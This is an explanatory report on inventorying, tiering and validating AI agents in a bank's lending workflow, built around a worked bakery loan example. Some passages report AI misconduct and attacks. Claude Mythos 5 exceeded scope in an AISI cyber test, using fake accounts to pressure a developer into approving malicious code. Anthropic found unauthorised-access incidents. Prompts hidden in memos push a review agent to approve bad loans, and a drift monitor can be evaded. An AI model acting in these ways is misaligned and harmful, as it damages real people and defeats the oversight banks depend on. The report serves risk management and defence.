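| Kind of link | Example in the loan workflow | Where the bank can find it |
|---|---|---|
| Delegation | The credit memo agent has the document reader check a page again | Workflow settings |
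| Messages | The document reader's remark about the deposit | Message logs |
| Shared memory | Every agent reads the same loan file | Access rights to the file |
| Shared tools | The credit memo and review agents search the lending policy with the same tool, which may return an old version to both | Tool settings and logs |
| Shared foundation model | Intake, credit memo and review all run on vendor C's model | Vendors' disclosures |
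| Feedback through a common environment | Approved loans become repayment data, which the bank uses to refit the scoring model that the credit memo agent runs | Analysis of outcomes over months or years |

Five agents have 5 × 4 = 20 possible directed links, because each can send something to the other four. The designers of the loan workflow intended only seven. Four links carry work forward from intake to document reader, credit memo, review and payment, and three let it go back one step at a time from review to intake. The inventory should mark the other thirteen as forbidden, so that a message from the intake agent straight to the payment agent sets off an alarm. This only works if the agents have no other way to influence each other. If all five can read and write to the loan file, any agent can influence any other through it, and all 20 links are open in practice.

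The links through vendor C's model existed from the first day, but the bank could not map them until vendors A and B disclosed which model their agents ran on. SR 26-2 warns that vendors might not share the code, data or methods behind a product. But a bank can require in the contract that the vendor disclose the foundation model's name and version.

The number of configurations grows much faster than the number of links. Suppose each agent has three live versions: the current one, an older one finishing files already in progress, and a new one on trial. Five agents give 3⁵ = 243 configurations, and six give 729. Even with five agents, a bank that makes 400 such loans a month would average fewer than two per configuration, too few to learn much about any one configuration.

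It is more useful to record which configuration handled each loan, and to limit how many configurations can occur, than to list all 243 in advance. If the bank lets only one agent at a time depart from its current version, there are 1 + 5 × 2 = 11 configurations. Vendor C can unknowingly break that rule, because its update changes three agents at once.

US supervisors do not require a graph of this kind. The OCC (2026) says its framework may help identify "transmission channels" between risks, but does not imply any requirement to add up those risks.

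### Tracing a failure through the graph

*Recursive Governance* is the most detailed proposal for using such a graph. (Sriram Nagaraj, who wrote it with Narayanan, appears to be the Nagaraj of Nagaraj and Lee, so the two papers are not independent support for each other.) In this proposal, software scans the configuration files that describe each agent and collects its foundation model, tools, prompt hash and declared dependencies. It scans again on a schedule and whenever somebody changes a file. Each agent becomes a node, and an edge runs from one agent to another if the second uses the first's output or calls it as a tool. If an agent depends on something outside the inventory, a person must investigate that dependency before the agent can be approved, and agents cannot run without approval.

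The graph cannot have loops, so that a computer can work through it from start to finish. Real workflows do have loops, so Narayanan and Nagaraj treat each round as a separate copy of the agents and cap the number of rounds. With a cap of three rounds, the five loan agents become 15 nodes.

When an agent fails a test, the software blocks every agent downstream of it, however many steps away. It also calculates a severity score for each agent,

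$$R^C = R + 15F + 5B,$$

where $R$ is the agent's own risk score, $F$ is the number of failed agents upstream of it and $B$ is the number of blocked ones. The score tells staff how deeply an agent is caught up in a failure, but doesn't decide whether to block it. Otherwise the riskiest agents could be blocked permanently just for having a high $R$.

Narayanan and Nagaraj tested this on an invented bank with 17 agents and 15 edges. They made a trade-execution agent at the top of the graph fail, and the software blocked the six agents downstream of it and left the other ten running. The paper proves that the rule blocks exactly the agents downstream of a failure, so this result was certain beforehand. The run checks the code but offers no evidence that failures in real banks spread along these edges.

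The second part of the proposal looks for drift, a gradual change in how an agent reasons. Software converts the reasoning that an agent writes down into a vector, a list of numbers arranged so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. It averages the vectors from approved test runs to get a baseline $g$, averages those from the latest 100 live runs to get $p$, and calculates

$$D = 1-\frac{g\cdot p}{\lVert g\rVert\,\lVert p\rVert}.$$

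$D$ is zero when the two averages point in the same direction and grows as they diverge. If $D$ exceeds a threshold, a person reviews a sample of the agent's reasoning. If it exceeds one and a half times that threshold, the software takes the agent offline and blocks everything downstream.

A common shortcut for setting the threshold is to split the 500 test runs of a top-tier agent into halves and measure how far apart their averages fall by chance. The expected gap is proportional to 1/250 + 1/250 = 0.008. In live use, however, the software compares an average of 500 runs with an average of 100, and that gap is proportional to 1/500 + 1/100 = 0.012, which is 50% larger. In the simulation, the shortcut flagged about 90% of top-tier agents that had not changed. Calibrating with samples of 500 and 100 removed the problem. This is probably the paper's most useful result for a bank, because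 it depends more on sample sizes than on anything invented for the simulation.

With the corrected threshold, the software flagged all seven agents that had drifted and none of the ten that had not. But the simulation used random numbers for the vectors and no language model. Narayanan and Nagaraj also made the drift large and added it only to the failed agent and the six downstream of it, so they built in the assumption that problems spread along the graph's links. They acknowledge that an agent's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer, and that an attacker who knows the baseline could stay under the threshold. A bank would also need its vendors to share that reasoning, and some may refuse.

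The graph adds little for the bakery's loan. Work can go back as well as forward, so each of the four agents before payment depends on the other three, and a failure in any of them would stop the whole workflow. Stopping may be the right response, but a bank can work that out without a graph. The graph helps more where workflows overlap, for instance when the mortgage department uses the same document reader.

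It would not have caught the $90,000 deposit, because every agent had passed its test and the graph only traces failures that a test has already found. A shared foundation model does not count as an edge either. Narayanan and Nagaraj record the model in each agent's entry and check with its provider for new versions, hourly for top-tier agents. A new version suspends every agent that runs on it until the agent has passed its tests again. If the bank placed its three vendor C agents in the top tier, one update would stop small-business lending until staff had collected 1,500 test runs and read at least 150 of them.

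Three researchers at Santander's AI lab propose a wider set of links. de la Chica Rodríguez, Vera Díaz and Delgado Romero (2026), in *Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory*, argue that agents can each pass their own checks and still break the law together. Their minimum set of controls begins with three records:

- An agent registry holds each agent's identity, version, owner, purpose, model lineage and deployment context.
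- An authority matrix sets out which actions each agent may take, by workflow, tool, type of data and jurisdiction.
- A dependency graph covers all six kinds of link in the table above, including shared models and common feedback.

The matrix and the graph are more useful together. The intake agent has no permission to pay anyone, so its row in the matrix would look harmless. But the graph shows that a sentence from an applicant's email can pass through intake, the loan file, the memo and the review to the payment agent. De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues describe this type of failure as individually valid permissions that combine into an unauthorised chain of actions.

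The Santander paper gives no rule for what to do when one node fails, beyond monitoring the graph and reducing agents' authority when something looks wrong. Narayanan and Nagaraj give such a rule but include too few kinds of link. A bank could combine the two proposals by adding foundation models and shared tools as nodes, so that a fault in vendor C's model reaches its three agents in one step. Neither paper reports that its proposal has been tried in a bank, and the Santander paper states that its proposal is not evidence of what Santander deploys.

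### How inventories fail

The bank may have agents that nobody decided to buy. Suppose an update to its customer-relations software adds an assistant that answers emails and edits loan files. The purchasing department approved the software years ago, so nobody reviews the assistant or adds it to the inventory. The bank may first notice it when loan files are edited under the software's old login faster than any employee could edit them. In Singapore, the bank would still be accountable for the assistant. CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026) reports that institutions' responsibility extends to AI that third parties develop, operate or provide.

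It is hard to tell how common such agents are. The Bank of England's survey can't be used to count them, because firms can only report the agents they know about. According to Rajah & Tann Asia's *Best Practices for AI Governance and Risk Management*, a handbook for Singapore's financial sector covers identifying where a firm uses AI as well as building the inventory. This suggests that firms are not expected to start with a complete list, but it is weak evidence and doesn't show how many such agents there are.

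Some agents exist too briefly to list individually. To read a 60-page tax return, the document reader might create four sub-agents, give each 15 pages and delete them a minute later. During that minute the workflow has nine agents and 72 possible links. A scan of configuration files would miss the sub-agents unless someone had described them in advance, although the logs might show several simultaneous tool calls under one login. Rather than list each sub-agent, the inventory should state in the document reader's own entry whether it may create sub-agents, how many, and with which permissions.

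A vendor can also change a model without changing its version number. The bank may be able to detect such a change by running old loan files through the agents again. If an update alters the outcome of 2% of files, the chance that $n$ files include at least one altered outcome is $1-0.98^n$, which is about 64% for 50 files and 98% for 200. Outcomes for the same file also vary between runs when nothing has been updated, so the bank must first measure how often this happens.

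The bank can't inspect the bakery's accounting agent, so it can't give the agent a proper entry. It can instead record a type of counterparty, such as "applicant's accounting agent", along with the channel it uses, the information it may receive and the actions its messages may trigger. The Monetary Authority of Singapore plans a "Know Your Agent" protocol that would help financial institutions establish an agent's identity, authority and mandate (Tan, 2026, *MAS lays groundwork for AI agents to make payments, manage funds*). With it, the bank could confirm that the agent acts for the bakery and may apply for $80,000, but it still wouldn't know how the agent will behave. According to Chia Der Jiun of the Monetary Authority, many institutions have yet to set terms or channels for such agents, so for now some agents may look like customers.

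### Whether automatic discovery closes the gaps

Anything that acts on a bank's systems needs a login, and most of what it does leaves a log. Software can search these logins and logs for signs of agents, such as traffic to foundation model suppliers, and compare the results with the inventory. This should work well for agents that the bank runs itself, such as the credit memo agent.

Using logs to find agents and links works less well when the agents run on a vendor's servers. The bank's logs would show a connection to vendor B but not vendor B's connection to vendor C, so the bank would not see the shared foundation model. An assistant inside purchased software uses that software's login, so it looks like an ordinary program in the logs. In both cases, the bank depends on contracts that require vendors to disclose new agents and the models behind them. Logs also don't show feedback between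 agents through repayment data, because the agents don't send each other messages.

The bank can also refuse to act for any agent that is not in the inventory. If the payment system accepts instructions only from registered logins, an unregistered agent may still read and write, but it can't send money directly. De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues rely on such checkpoints, and they accept that their design should be narrowed or rejected if important actions can bypass them. An unregistered assistant that edits the loan file can bypass the payment checkpoint, because the review agent may then approve the payment for it.

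A bank could estimate how many agents it is still missing by adapting a method biologists use to count animals. Suppose a search of logs and logins finds 60 agents, a separate survey of departments finds 50, and 40 are on both lists. The bank knows of 70 agents. If the two searches are independent, the total is about 60 × 50 / 40 = 75, which leaves five that neither search found. The true number is probably higher, because both searches are likely to miss an agent embedded in a vendor's product.

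## Ranking agents by the harm they could do

A large bank may have hundreds of agents in its inventory and cannot test them all with equal care. It therefore sorts them into tiers, or risk classes, and gives the higher tiers more testing, closer monitoring and tighter permissions. A dangerous agent placed in too low a tier gets only light testing, and validators spend weeks on agents that could do little damage if those are placed too high.

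### From complexity to consequence

Banks already sort their models in this way. The OCC (2026) described a "risk-based approach" to model risk when it announced SR 26-2. A common method scores each model on materiality (how much money or how many customers depend on its output) and complexity (how hard it is to understand and test). The bakery's bank uses its scoring model to make 400 small-business loans a month, so the model is highly material, though its formula is only moderately complex. Validators might review it every year, and review a more intricate model that forecasts demand for cash at branches only every three years.

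Scoring complexity is reasonable when the main danger is a wrong estimate, because errors are harder to find in a complicated model. For agents, it can put those that could do the most harm at the bottom of the ranking. By complexity alone, the payment agent would come last of the bank's five.

The OCC tells examiners that a bank may instead classify a use of AI by its potential consequences, the transfer of agency and the degree of human oversight. Transfer of agency is roughly how much of a decision the bank has handed over to the AI. For example, the credit memo agent only recommends a loan, while the review agent can approve one. Morrison Foerster describes two forms of oversight. A human in the loop approves an action before it happens, while a human on the loop watches and has both the authority and the practical ability to step in. An employee who sees payments two seconds before they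 leave has the authority to step in but not enough time to do so.

Materiality still matters, since examiners are to fit their work to the materiality of each use, according to Newsroom America. Complexity still counts too, through explainability, which Morrison Foerster lists as a possible factor along with reversibility, data sensitivity and the scope of an agent's permissions. Explainability is worth keeping because staff will struggle to correct an agent if they cannot explain what it did.

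The OCC presents its tiering method as illustrative, so a bank can define its own tiers. The table shows how the bakery's bank might define them.

| Agent | Worst thing it can do directly | What it decides | Who checks first | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intake | Mislead an applicant about the loan | Which papers to request | Nobody | Medium |
| Document reading | Record the wrong revenue | Which figures to extract | The credit memo and review agents | Low |
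| Credit memo | Recommend too large a loan | Amount and terms, as advice | The review agent | Medium |
| Review | Approve a bad loan of up to $100,000 | Whether to lend | Nobody | High |
| Payment | Send the money to the wrong account | Very little | Nobody | High |

Setting an agent's tier by how much oversight it has is circular, because the tier is supposed to determine how much oversight the agent needs. A bank could add a loan officer to the workflow, lower the review agent's tier, and use that to justify lighter testing. That would be a mistake if the officer has only two minutes to check each file. De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues add that an analyst who has not exercised judgement for years cannot meaningfully review a credit agent. It is safer to set the tier as if nobody were checking the agent, and to count the officer as a control afterwards.

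### Five levels of authority

A tier describes how much harm an agent could do. The bank also has to decide how much the agent may do without asking, and the Santander paper proposes five levels for this.

| Level | Name | What the agent may do | Example in lending |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | Supervised | Nothing takes effect until a person has reviewed it | An officer reads every email before it goes to the bakery |
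| L1 | Assisted | The agent proposes and gives its reasoning; a person approves within a set time | The agents recommend a $150,000 loan and an officer decides |
| L2 | Monitored | The agent acts alone within tight limits, under real-time monitoring, and hands over when it reaches a limit | The review agent approves an $80,000 loan while staff watch for unusual approvals |
| L3 | Delegated | The agent acts alone within broad limits, and people audit it periodically | Staff check a sample of approved loans each quarter |
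| L4 | Autonomous | People look only at exceptions, after the event | An agent sorts incoming documents into folders |

A higher level gives the agent more freedom. Agents in higher risk tiers should usually run at lower levels, because the paper reserves L4 for well-understood work with little risk of catastrophe and L3 for stable work with a long record of compliance. If nobody monitors the review agent's approvals in real time when it goes live, the bank is running it at L3 before it has that record.

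One agent can also have several levels. The review agent is at L1 for a $150,000 loan and at L2 for the bakery's loan, so the inventory should record a level for each kind of action an agent takes. De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues distinguish what an agent can do (its capability) from what it may do in a given context (its authority). An agent may take some actions alone, must refer others to a person, and is forbidden from taking others whatever its level. For example, the payment agent might pay an approved $80,000 loan alone and refer any payment above $100,000 to a person, but never pay into any account other than the borrower's.

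An agent moves up a level only if a person approves the change in writing, with evidence from stress tests or simulated attacks, a way to reverse it, and an expiry date. For important uses, independent validators also have to agree. A single violation or repeated attempts to exceed a limit can trigger an immediate downgrade. It seems right to make downgrades much easier than upgrades, because a mistaken upgrade could lose the bank a loan, which is worse than the delay from a mistaken downgrade.

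The paper calls the five levels an "executive simplification" and recommends a fuller profile of each agent. It warns against reducing the profile to a single score in which good marks offset bad ones. Suppose a bank scores ten features of each agent from 1 (safe) to 5 (dangerous) and takes the average. The payment agent gets 5 for materiality, access to critical tools, security risk and irreversibility, and 1 for the other six features. Its average is (4 × 5 + 6 × 1) / 10 = 2.6. An intake agent that gets 3 for every feature averages 3, so the average ranks the payment agent as less dangerous. De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues would treat access to payments and the right to take irreversible actions as separate hard limits that no other score can offset.

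### Calculating expected harm

Nagaraj and Lee's version of the credit-loss formula gives a more quantitative way to rank agents. Written out in full, with $h$ as the chance of harm in any one step and $T$ as the number of steps before a person looks, it is

$$\text{expected harm} = \left[1-(1-h)^T\right]\times M(1-\psi)\times B.$$

Here $M$ is the size of the harm if nobody repairs it, $B$ is the blast radius, and $\psi$ is the chance of recovery. $\psi$ is the probability that the bank detects the harm in time multiplied by the probability that it can then repair it.

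Suppose the payment agent could send the bakery's $80,000 to the wrong account. The bank has a 60% chance of noticing in time and, if it notices, a 50% chance of getting the money back. Then $\psi$ = 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, and the severity is $80,000 × 0.7 = $56,000. With $h$ = 0.001 and 20 steps, the probability of a harmful action is about 2%. If one action can affect only one loan, the expected harm is about $1,100. This is more than the $960 the bank expects to lose from default on the same loan, so one harmful step in a thousand is far too many for an agent that can move the whole amount.

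Over 200 steps, the probability rises to about 18%. Ten times as many steps give only about nine times the risk, because a task with two harmful actions counts only once. The average number of harmful actions, $hT$, rises exactly in proportion to the number of steps, from 0.02 to 0.2.

Risk could rise more than in proportion to the number of steps if $h$ grew during the task, for instance because an agent builds on its own earlier mistakes. If $h$ started at 0.1% and rose by 0.01 percentage points with every step, the probability would be 3.8% after 20 steps and 11.1% after 40. Long unsupervised tasks may well behave like this, but the formula assumes that $h$ stays constant.

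The blast radius should include permissions that the agent does not normally use. Banks make a similar adjustment for credit lines. If a firm has drawn $40,000 of a $100,000 line, the bank may also count half of the unused $60,000, for a total exposure of $70,000, because firms in trouble tend to draw on what is left. Similarly, an attacker can use permissions that the agent normally leaves unused. Suppose the payment agent releases loans one at a time, but its login could release 50 in a batch. Its blast radius is one loan on an ordinary day and up to 50 under attack, which would raise the expected harm from $1,100 to about $55,000. Removing the batch permission would be an easy way to reduce that harm.

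The bank can read $T$ and $B$ from the design of the workflow and test parts of $\psi$ by practising recovery, but $h$ is much harder to estimate. If an agent takes $n$ steps and none is harmful, the bank can be 95% confident that $h$ is below about $3/n$. At 400 loans a month and 20 steps per loan, a month without a harmful step shows only that $h$ is probably below 0.04%. To show that $h$ is below one in 100,000, the bank would need about 300,000 steps without harm. That would take just over three years, and vendors will have updated the agent many times by then. The evidence would also cover only the conditions during those years, and attackers try to create new conditions.

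Nagaraj and Lee therefore rank agents by autonomy, reversibility and blast radius, which correspond to $T$, $\psi$ and $B$. They leave out $h$, which is sensible, but it means two agents can share a tier even if one makes mistakes far more often than the other.

### Why the factors rise together under attack

Multiplying the averages of the three factors understates expected harm because an attack raises all three in the same task, for instance by suppressing logs and exploiting permissions that the agent rarely uses. Banks have a similar problem, which they call wrong-way risk, when a borrower's debt to the bank grows just as the borrower becomes less able to pay.

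In Nagaraj and Lee's simulation, a customer-service agent handles 500,000 tasks of 12 steps each, and attackers target 3% of them. An attack raises the chance of a harmful financial action from 0.4% to 18% per step, so the chance of at least one in a 12-step task rises from about 4.7% to 91%. The share of harm the bank fails to recover rises from 15% to 75%, and the blast radius grows by a factor of 2.5. Multiplied together, these increases give an attacked task roughly 240 times the expected harm of a normal one, before counting a separate class of irreversible transfers.

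Multiplying the averages gave a loss of $838 per task, but the true average loss was $1,775. The true average is also a poor guide to the worst cases, because one task in a thousand lost more than $373,084. A bank that ranked agents only by average loss could rank this agent as less harmful than one that loses exactly $2,000 on every task.

Nagaraj and Lee also tested what happens when conditions worsen after the bank has set its controls. Moderately worsening every factor at once broke all the limits on harm, by 1.5 to 2.3 times, whereas no single change broke them all. Staff should therefore vary the factors together when they check whether a tier is high enough.

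Nagaraj and Lee did not estimate these inputs from data, so the direction of the effect is much better supported than its size. For now, a bank can use the formula to sort agents into broad classes, but not to say that one agent is 20% riskier than another.

### Why a workflow's tier differs from its members' tiers

The formula gives one reason to rank the loan workflow separately. If each of the five agents takes 20 steps, each has about a 2% chance of a harmful action at $h$ = 0.001. But no employee looks at the file between agents, so the workflow runs for 100 steps without a check. If the steps are independent, the chance of at least one harmful action is about 9.5%.

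Low-tier agents can also determine what high-tier agents do. The document reader has no permission to lend or pay, but suppose the bank's policy limits a small-business loan to 20% of annual revenue. The bakery's recorded revenue of $410,000 gives a limit of $82,000, so its $80,000 loan is allowed. If $90,000 of the recorded revenue was the owner's own money, true revenue is $320,000 and the limit falls to $64,000. Because of the document reader's figure, the high-tier agents have lent $16,000 too much. If the same fault affected 5% of the bank's 400 monthly loans, the bank would lend $320,000 a month above its limit, though it would lose money only where borrowers defaulted.

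Permissions can also form a chain, in which each one is reasonable but together they allow something nobody at the bank approved. Suppose the intake agent may correct an applicant's details in the loan file, including the account number, because people make typing errors. The payment agent may pay any approved loan into the account listed in the file. After the review agent approves the bakery's loan, a thief posing as the owner emails the intake agent and asks it to correct the account number. The intake agent updates the file, and the payment agent sends $80,000 to the thief.

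The tiers in the table above don't show this. The payment agent is in the high tier and the intake agent is in the medium tier because only the payment agent can move money. The danger is that the intake agent can write an account number that the payment agent will accept as correct.

### Choosing a rule for the workflow

The bank could give a workflow the tier of its highest member. Staff can find this in the inventory in a few minutes, and it gives the right answer for the loan workflow, which is high. But this method fails when the danger comes only from the combination of agents. Suppose the bank removes the review and payment agents and lets a loan officer decide every loan. The three remaining agents are in the medium and low tiers, so the workflow gets a medium tier. The credit memo agent may read the accounts of similar businesses for comparison, but cannot write to anyone outside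 the bank. It sends the intake agent a question about why the bakery earns so much less than a named competitor, and includes the competitor's revenue. The intake agent forwards the question to the bakery's owner. Two medium-tier agents have now disclosed another customer's revenue, and the bank cannot undo the disclosure.

Another rule ranks each agent by the most harmful action that its output can reach. Staff would list what each agent can write and which agents read it, then follow those links to the final actions. This would reveal both the redirected payment and the disclosure. However, all five agents share the loan file, so all of them can reach the payment and would land in the top tier. Narayanan and Nagaraj propose 500 test runs per top-tier agent, so the bank would need 2,500 runs instead of the 1,000 for the review and payment agents alone. With every agent in the same tier,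 staff also could not use the ranking to decide where to look first.

Better design can lower an agent's ranking under this rule. If the bank locks the account number when it approves a loan, and requires an employee to confirm any later change, the thief's email can no longer redirect the money, so staff can remove that link from the analysis. The ranking is only as good as the bank's record of links, though, and it can change even when the agent doesn't. If the mortgage department connects the same document reader to its own payment system, the reader can reach far larger sums.

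A bank can also give the workflow a separate tier, based on what the whole process can do to customers and to the bank's money. This is closest to the OCC's practice of classifying uses. It takes more judgement than the other rules, so the business unit will have room to argue for a lower tier. Staff must also revisit the tier whenever any member, permission or link changes. Validators cannot tell from the workflow's tier how closely to examine each agent.

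| Rule | Tier for the loan workflow | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Highest member | High | Misses harm that only a combination can do |
| Most harmful reachable action | High, and high for every agent | Heavy testing, and a need for a complete record of links |
| Separate workflow tier | High | More judgement, and a fresh review after each change |

For the loan workflow, a combination is probably best. The bank would give the workflow its own tier, at least as high as its highest member's. It would trace reachable actions only for the few outcomes it cannot easily reverse, such as payments and disclosures of customer data. The document reader could then stay in the low tier for most of its work, but validators would test its revenue figures as strictly as the review agent's approvals, because a wrong figure can turn a refusal into a loan.

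## Validating one agent when vendors supply its parts

The review agent is in the high tier because its approval can release up to $100,000 before any employee looks at the file. Vendor B built it on vendor C's foundation model, and the bank contributed only a summary of its lending policy. Validators can start with the steps they already use for models, but passing those steps is no evidence that the agent will work well with the other four agents in the workflow.

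### The usual steps, applied to the review agent

Validators start with conceptual soundness, the review of a model's design. For the scoring model, they can ask whether heavily indebted firms default more often and whether the formula reflects this. Nobody has a comparable theory of why vendor C's foundation model should notice a faulty memo. In SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve and OCC accepted that, for some models, comparing them with other models may be more practical than reviewing the theory. A validator can borrow this idea for an agent by giving the same 200 memos to the review agent, a simple checklist program and an experienced loan officer. If the agent finds no more faults than the checklist program, the bank probably doesn't need an agent for this job.

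A validator can also learn a lot from how vendor B divided the work between the foundation model and ordinary software. A line of code can check the bank's limit of 20% of annual revenue correctly every time, while a foundation model will sometimes get the sum wrong or accept a persuasive reason for an exception. The $100,000 limit belongs in the software that records decisions, where nothing written in a loan file can change it. Grant Thornton, an accounting and consulting firm that has proposed a validation framework for agents, lists unsuitable tools, badly configured prompts and too much autonomy among the design faults to look for.

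The bank's own summary of its lending policy needs the same scrutiny. Suppose the full policy excludes the owner's own deposits from revenue, but the summary omits this rule. The agent could then follow its instructions perfectly and still approve the bakery's loan on revenue of $410,000.

The next step is data review, in which validators following SR 11-7 check whether the data used to build a model represents the bank's customers. They cannot do this for vendor C's foundation model, because vendor C keeps its training data secret. They can check what the agent reads while it works, which according to Grant Thornton includes prompts, conversation history, retrieved documents and standing instructions. For example, they can check whether the policy search returns the current version and whether the extracted figures reach the agent with their remarks attached.

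The bank also needs to review the test files. If it uses old loan applications, a file from 2023 may contain a 2025 letter about missed payments, which reveals the outcome. The bank knows how its approved loans turned out but much less about the firms it refused. Vendor B may also have used some of these files to improve its product, so the agent's results on them may not show how it handles new applications.

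For outcomes analysis, planting errors is faster than waiting years for defaults. A validator could take 200 sound memos, put one error in each of 100 of them, and leave the rest unchanged. If the agent returns 92 of the faulty memos, its true detection rate is probably between 85% and 96%. The validator also needs to know how many sound memos the agent returned, since an agent that returned everything would catch every error. Loan officers who review the same 200 memos provide a benchmark. The eight missed errors deserve a close look, because if all eight involve owners' deposits, the agent has one serious weakness rather than a general tendency to miss errors.

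Sensitivity tests carry over well to agents. If the validator rewords a memo, reorders the documents or replaces the owner's name, the decision should stay the same. Other small changes should alter it. For example, with revenue of $410,000, the agent can approve $82,000 but not $82,001. The validator also has to rerun some files unchanged to see how much the decisions vary without any edits.

For stress tests, the validator can remove a tax return, add a second bank statement that contradicts the first, or make the policy search fail halfway through. Grant Thornton uses such conditions to tell an isolated bad output from a systematic weakness. The FDIC (2024) version of the 2011 guidance says managers should plan how to use the results, such as by changing the model, relying on it less or limiting its use. If the review agent makes three times as many errors on files of more than 100 pages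 as on shorter ones, the bank can send the long files to loan officers.

### Judging how the agent reached its answer

A model only has to give the right estimate, but an agent can give the right answer and still do something unacceptable in reaching it. The review agent might approve a sound loan without opening the lending policy, and be right only because this memo contained no errors. Validators therefore have to examine the trajectory, the full recorded sequence of an agent's steps, tool calls and messages in one task.

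In a cybersecurity test, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, asked Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the intended scope and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). It used fake accounts to pressure a real developer into approving malicious code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). A score based only on whether the model found the data would have missed these actions. The test ran with internet access and without the usual cyber safeguards, so the 9-in-43 rate does not predict how often an agent would act this way in a loan workflow.

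The bank should write its pass criteria before testing starts. The table gives a possible set for the review agent, with percentages chosen for illustration.

| What validators check | Pass criterion | How they check it |
|---|---|---|
| Reading before deciding | The agent opens the memo, the extracted figures and the current policy in every run | Software searches the logs |
| Tool use | Every decision goes to the correct loan number | Software compares the numbers |
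| Required approvals | Every loan above $100,000 goes to a loan officer | Software compares decisions with amounts |
| Side effects | Nothing changes except the decision record | Software compares copies of the test system from before and after the run |
| Unclear files | The agent returns or refers at least 95% of files with contradictory documents | Validators plant the contradictions |
| Stated reasons | The reasons match what the agent read in at least 98% of a sample | People read the sample |

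These criteria do not prescribe an order of steps. The agent may read the policy before or after the memo, and a validator who required one order would fail many good runs. But a single skipped approval is enough to send the agent back to vendor B.

If the agent tries to approve a $150,000 loan and the bank's software blocks it, the validator should still count the run as a failure. Otherwise the validator tests only the software's limit and doesn't learn what the agent would do if somebody set that limit wrongly. The evidence should come from the bank's own logs where possible, because an agent can write that it checked the policy when it didn't.

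### How many runs are enough

Suppose the agent has a probability $p$ of skipping a required approval in any one run. The probability of seeing no skipped approval in $n$ independent runs is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which a clean result would be only 5% likely:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

The bank therefore needs about 3,000 clean runs to show that the rate is below 1 in 1,000. The next table converts the bound into loans, assuming 400 a month.

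| Clean runs | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a month at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 4 |
| 500 | 0.6% | 2.4 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.4 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 0.04 |

An agent could therefore pass the 500 runs that Narayanan and Nagaraj propose for the top tier and still skip two approvals a month. One failure in 3,000 runs raises the bound to about 0.16%, and the bank would have to extend the test to about 4,700 runs, with no further failure, to get back to 0.1%. Validators should fix the number of runs in advance. If they continue until they get 3,000 clean runs in a row, even a poor agent will eventually pass.

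The formula assumes independent runs. A bank with only 300 suitable files could run each of them ten times, but runs of the same file tend to give similar results. If the correlation between them is 0.5, a common rough correction divides the number of runs by 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5. The 3,000 runs are then equivalent to about 545 independent runs, and the bound is 0.55%. Repetition is still necessary to find intermittent failures. At a rate of 9 in 43, someone who ran AISI's test five times would have had about a 31% chance of seeing no failures.

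A low average failure rate can also hide a high rate in one category. If only 30 of the 3,000 files include handwritten accounts, the clean result only puts an upper bound of about 10% on the failure rate for those files. Validators should choose extra files from the categories that worry them most.

Strictly speaking, changing the prompt restarts the count, because the 3,000 runs tested a different configuration. A validator might accept a corrected spelling mistake after a few hundred runs, but that is a judgement and doesn't follow from the formula. Repeated changes are a worse problem. If vendor B rewrites the prompt after each failure until the agent passes on the same files, the prompt suits those files, and only new ones can show whether it works elsewhere. The bank should therefore keep some files that the vendor never sees.

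People and software also miss failures. If they notice only 60% of side effects, 3,000 apparently clean runs count as only 1,800, and the bound rises to 0.17%. Anthropic had a related problem when it used an AI agent to search about 141,000 test transcripts for cases in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real systems. The search overlooked a set of transcripts, one of which contained a fourth incident, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe.

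None of these corrections helps against an adaptive attacker, who does not pick files at random. Suppose one in every 1,000 differently worded instructions, hidden in a memo, causes the review agent to approve a bad loan. By the same calculation as before, an attacker who tries 3,000 has a 95% chance of finding at least one that works. The attacker can then reuse that wording, so the agent may fail on nearly every later attempt. For attacks, the validator should report how many attempts skilled testers made, what they knew about the agent and what they achieved, without converting the result into a failure rate for ordinary loans.

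### What banks can ask of vendors

Validation depends on evidence that vendors often hold. RiskSpan, a firm that validates models for banks, lists the usual gaps: validators cannot interview the developer or read the code, the documentation is inadequate, and nobody can explain the effect of custom settings. RiskSpan explains elsewhere that, under SR 11-7, banks were to obtain evidence of how the vendor had developed and tested the product, and to validate their own use of it.

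SR 26-2, the newer guidance, covers vendor models more briefly than SR 11-7. IBM finds the two documents consistent in direction, but SR 11-7 more detailed on choosing vendors and on what to do when a bank cannot see the code. SR 26-2 describes sound practice as understanding a vendor model's design, development data and performance, monitoring its results, and justifying any customisation. Under that approach, the bank would have to document why it summarised its lending policy as it did.

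The review agent adds a layer that neither document covers in detail. The bank's contract is with vendor B, which may know no more than the bank about how vendor C trained the foundation model. So vendor B could answer every question honestly without explaining the most important part.

Rules on vendors in general, known as third-party risk guidance, apply to agents whether or not a bank calls them models. On 11 September 2026 the Federal Reserve, FDIC, OCC and the credit union regulator proposed replacing their 2023 guidance on this subject. Morrison Foerster's *Banking Agencies Issue Proposed Updated Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026) describes several changes that would affect the validation of agents:

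- The agencies would drop their lists of factors to consider in contract negotiations and ongoing monitoring.
- A bank could accept a newer vendor that cannot share certain information, if it decides that other factors compensate.
- Extra scrutiny would depend on whether a relationship is "higher-risk", instead of whether it supports a critical activity.
- Banks could pool their work, for example by joining a consortium or relying on a standard-setting organisation.

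The proposed guidance would not be binding, and banks would remain liable for what vendors do when carrying out regulated banking activities. On 13 November, the agencies extended the comment deadline from 16 November to 16 December, according to Newsroom America's *Four Federal Regulators Extend Comment Period on Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026), so the old guidance still applies.

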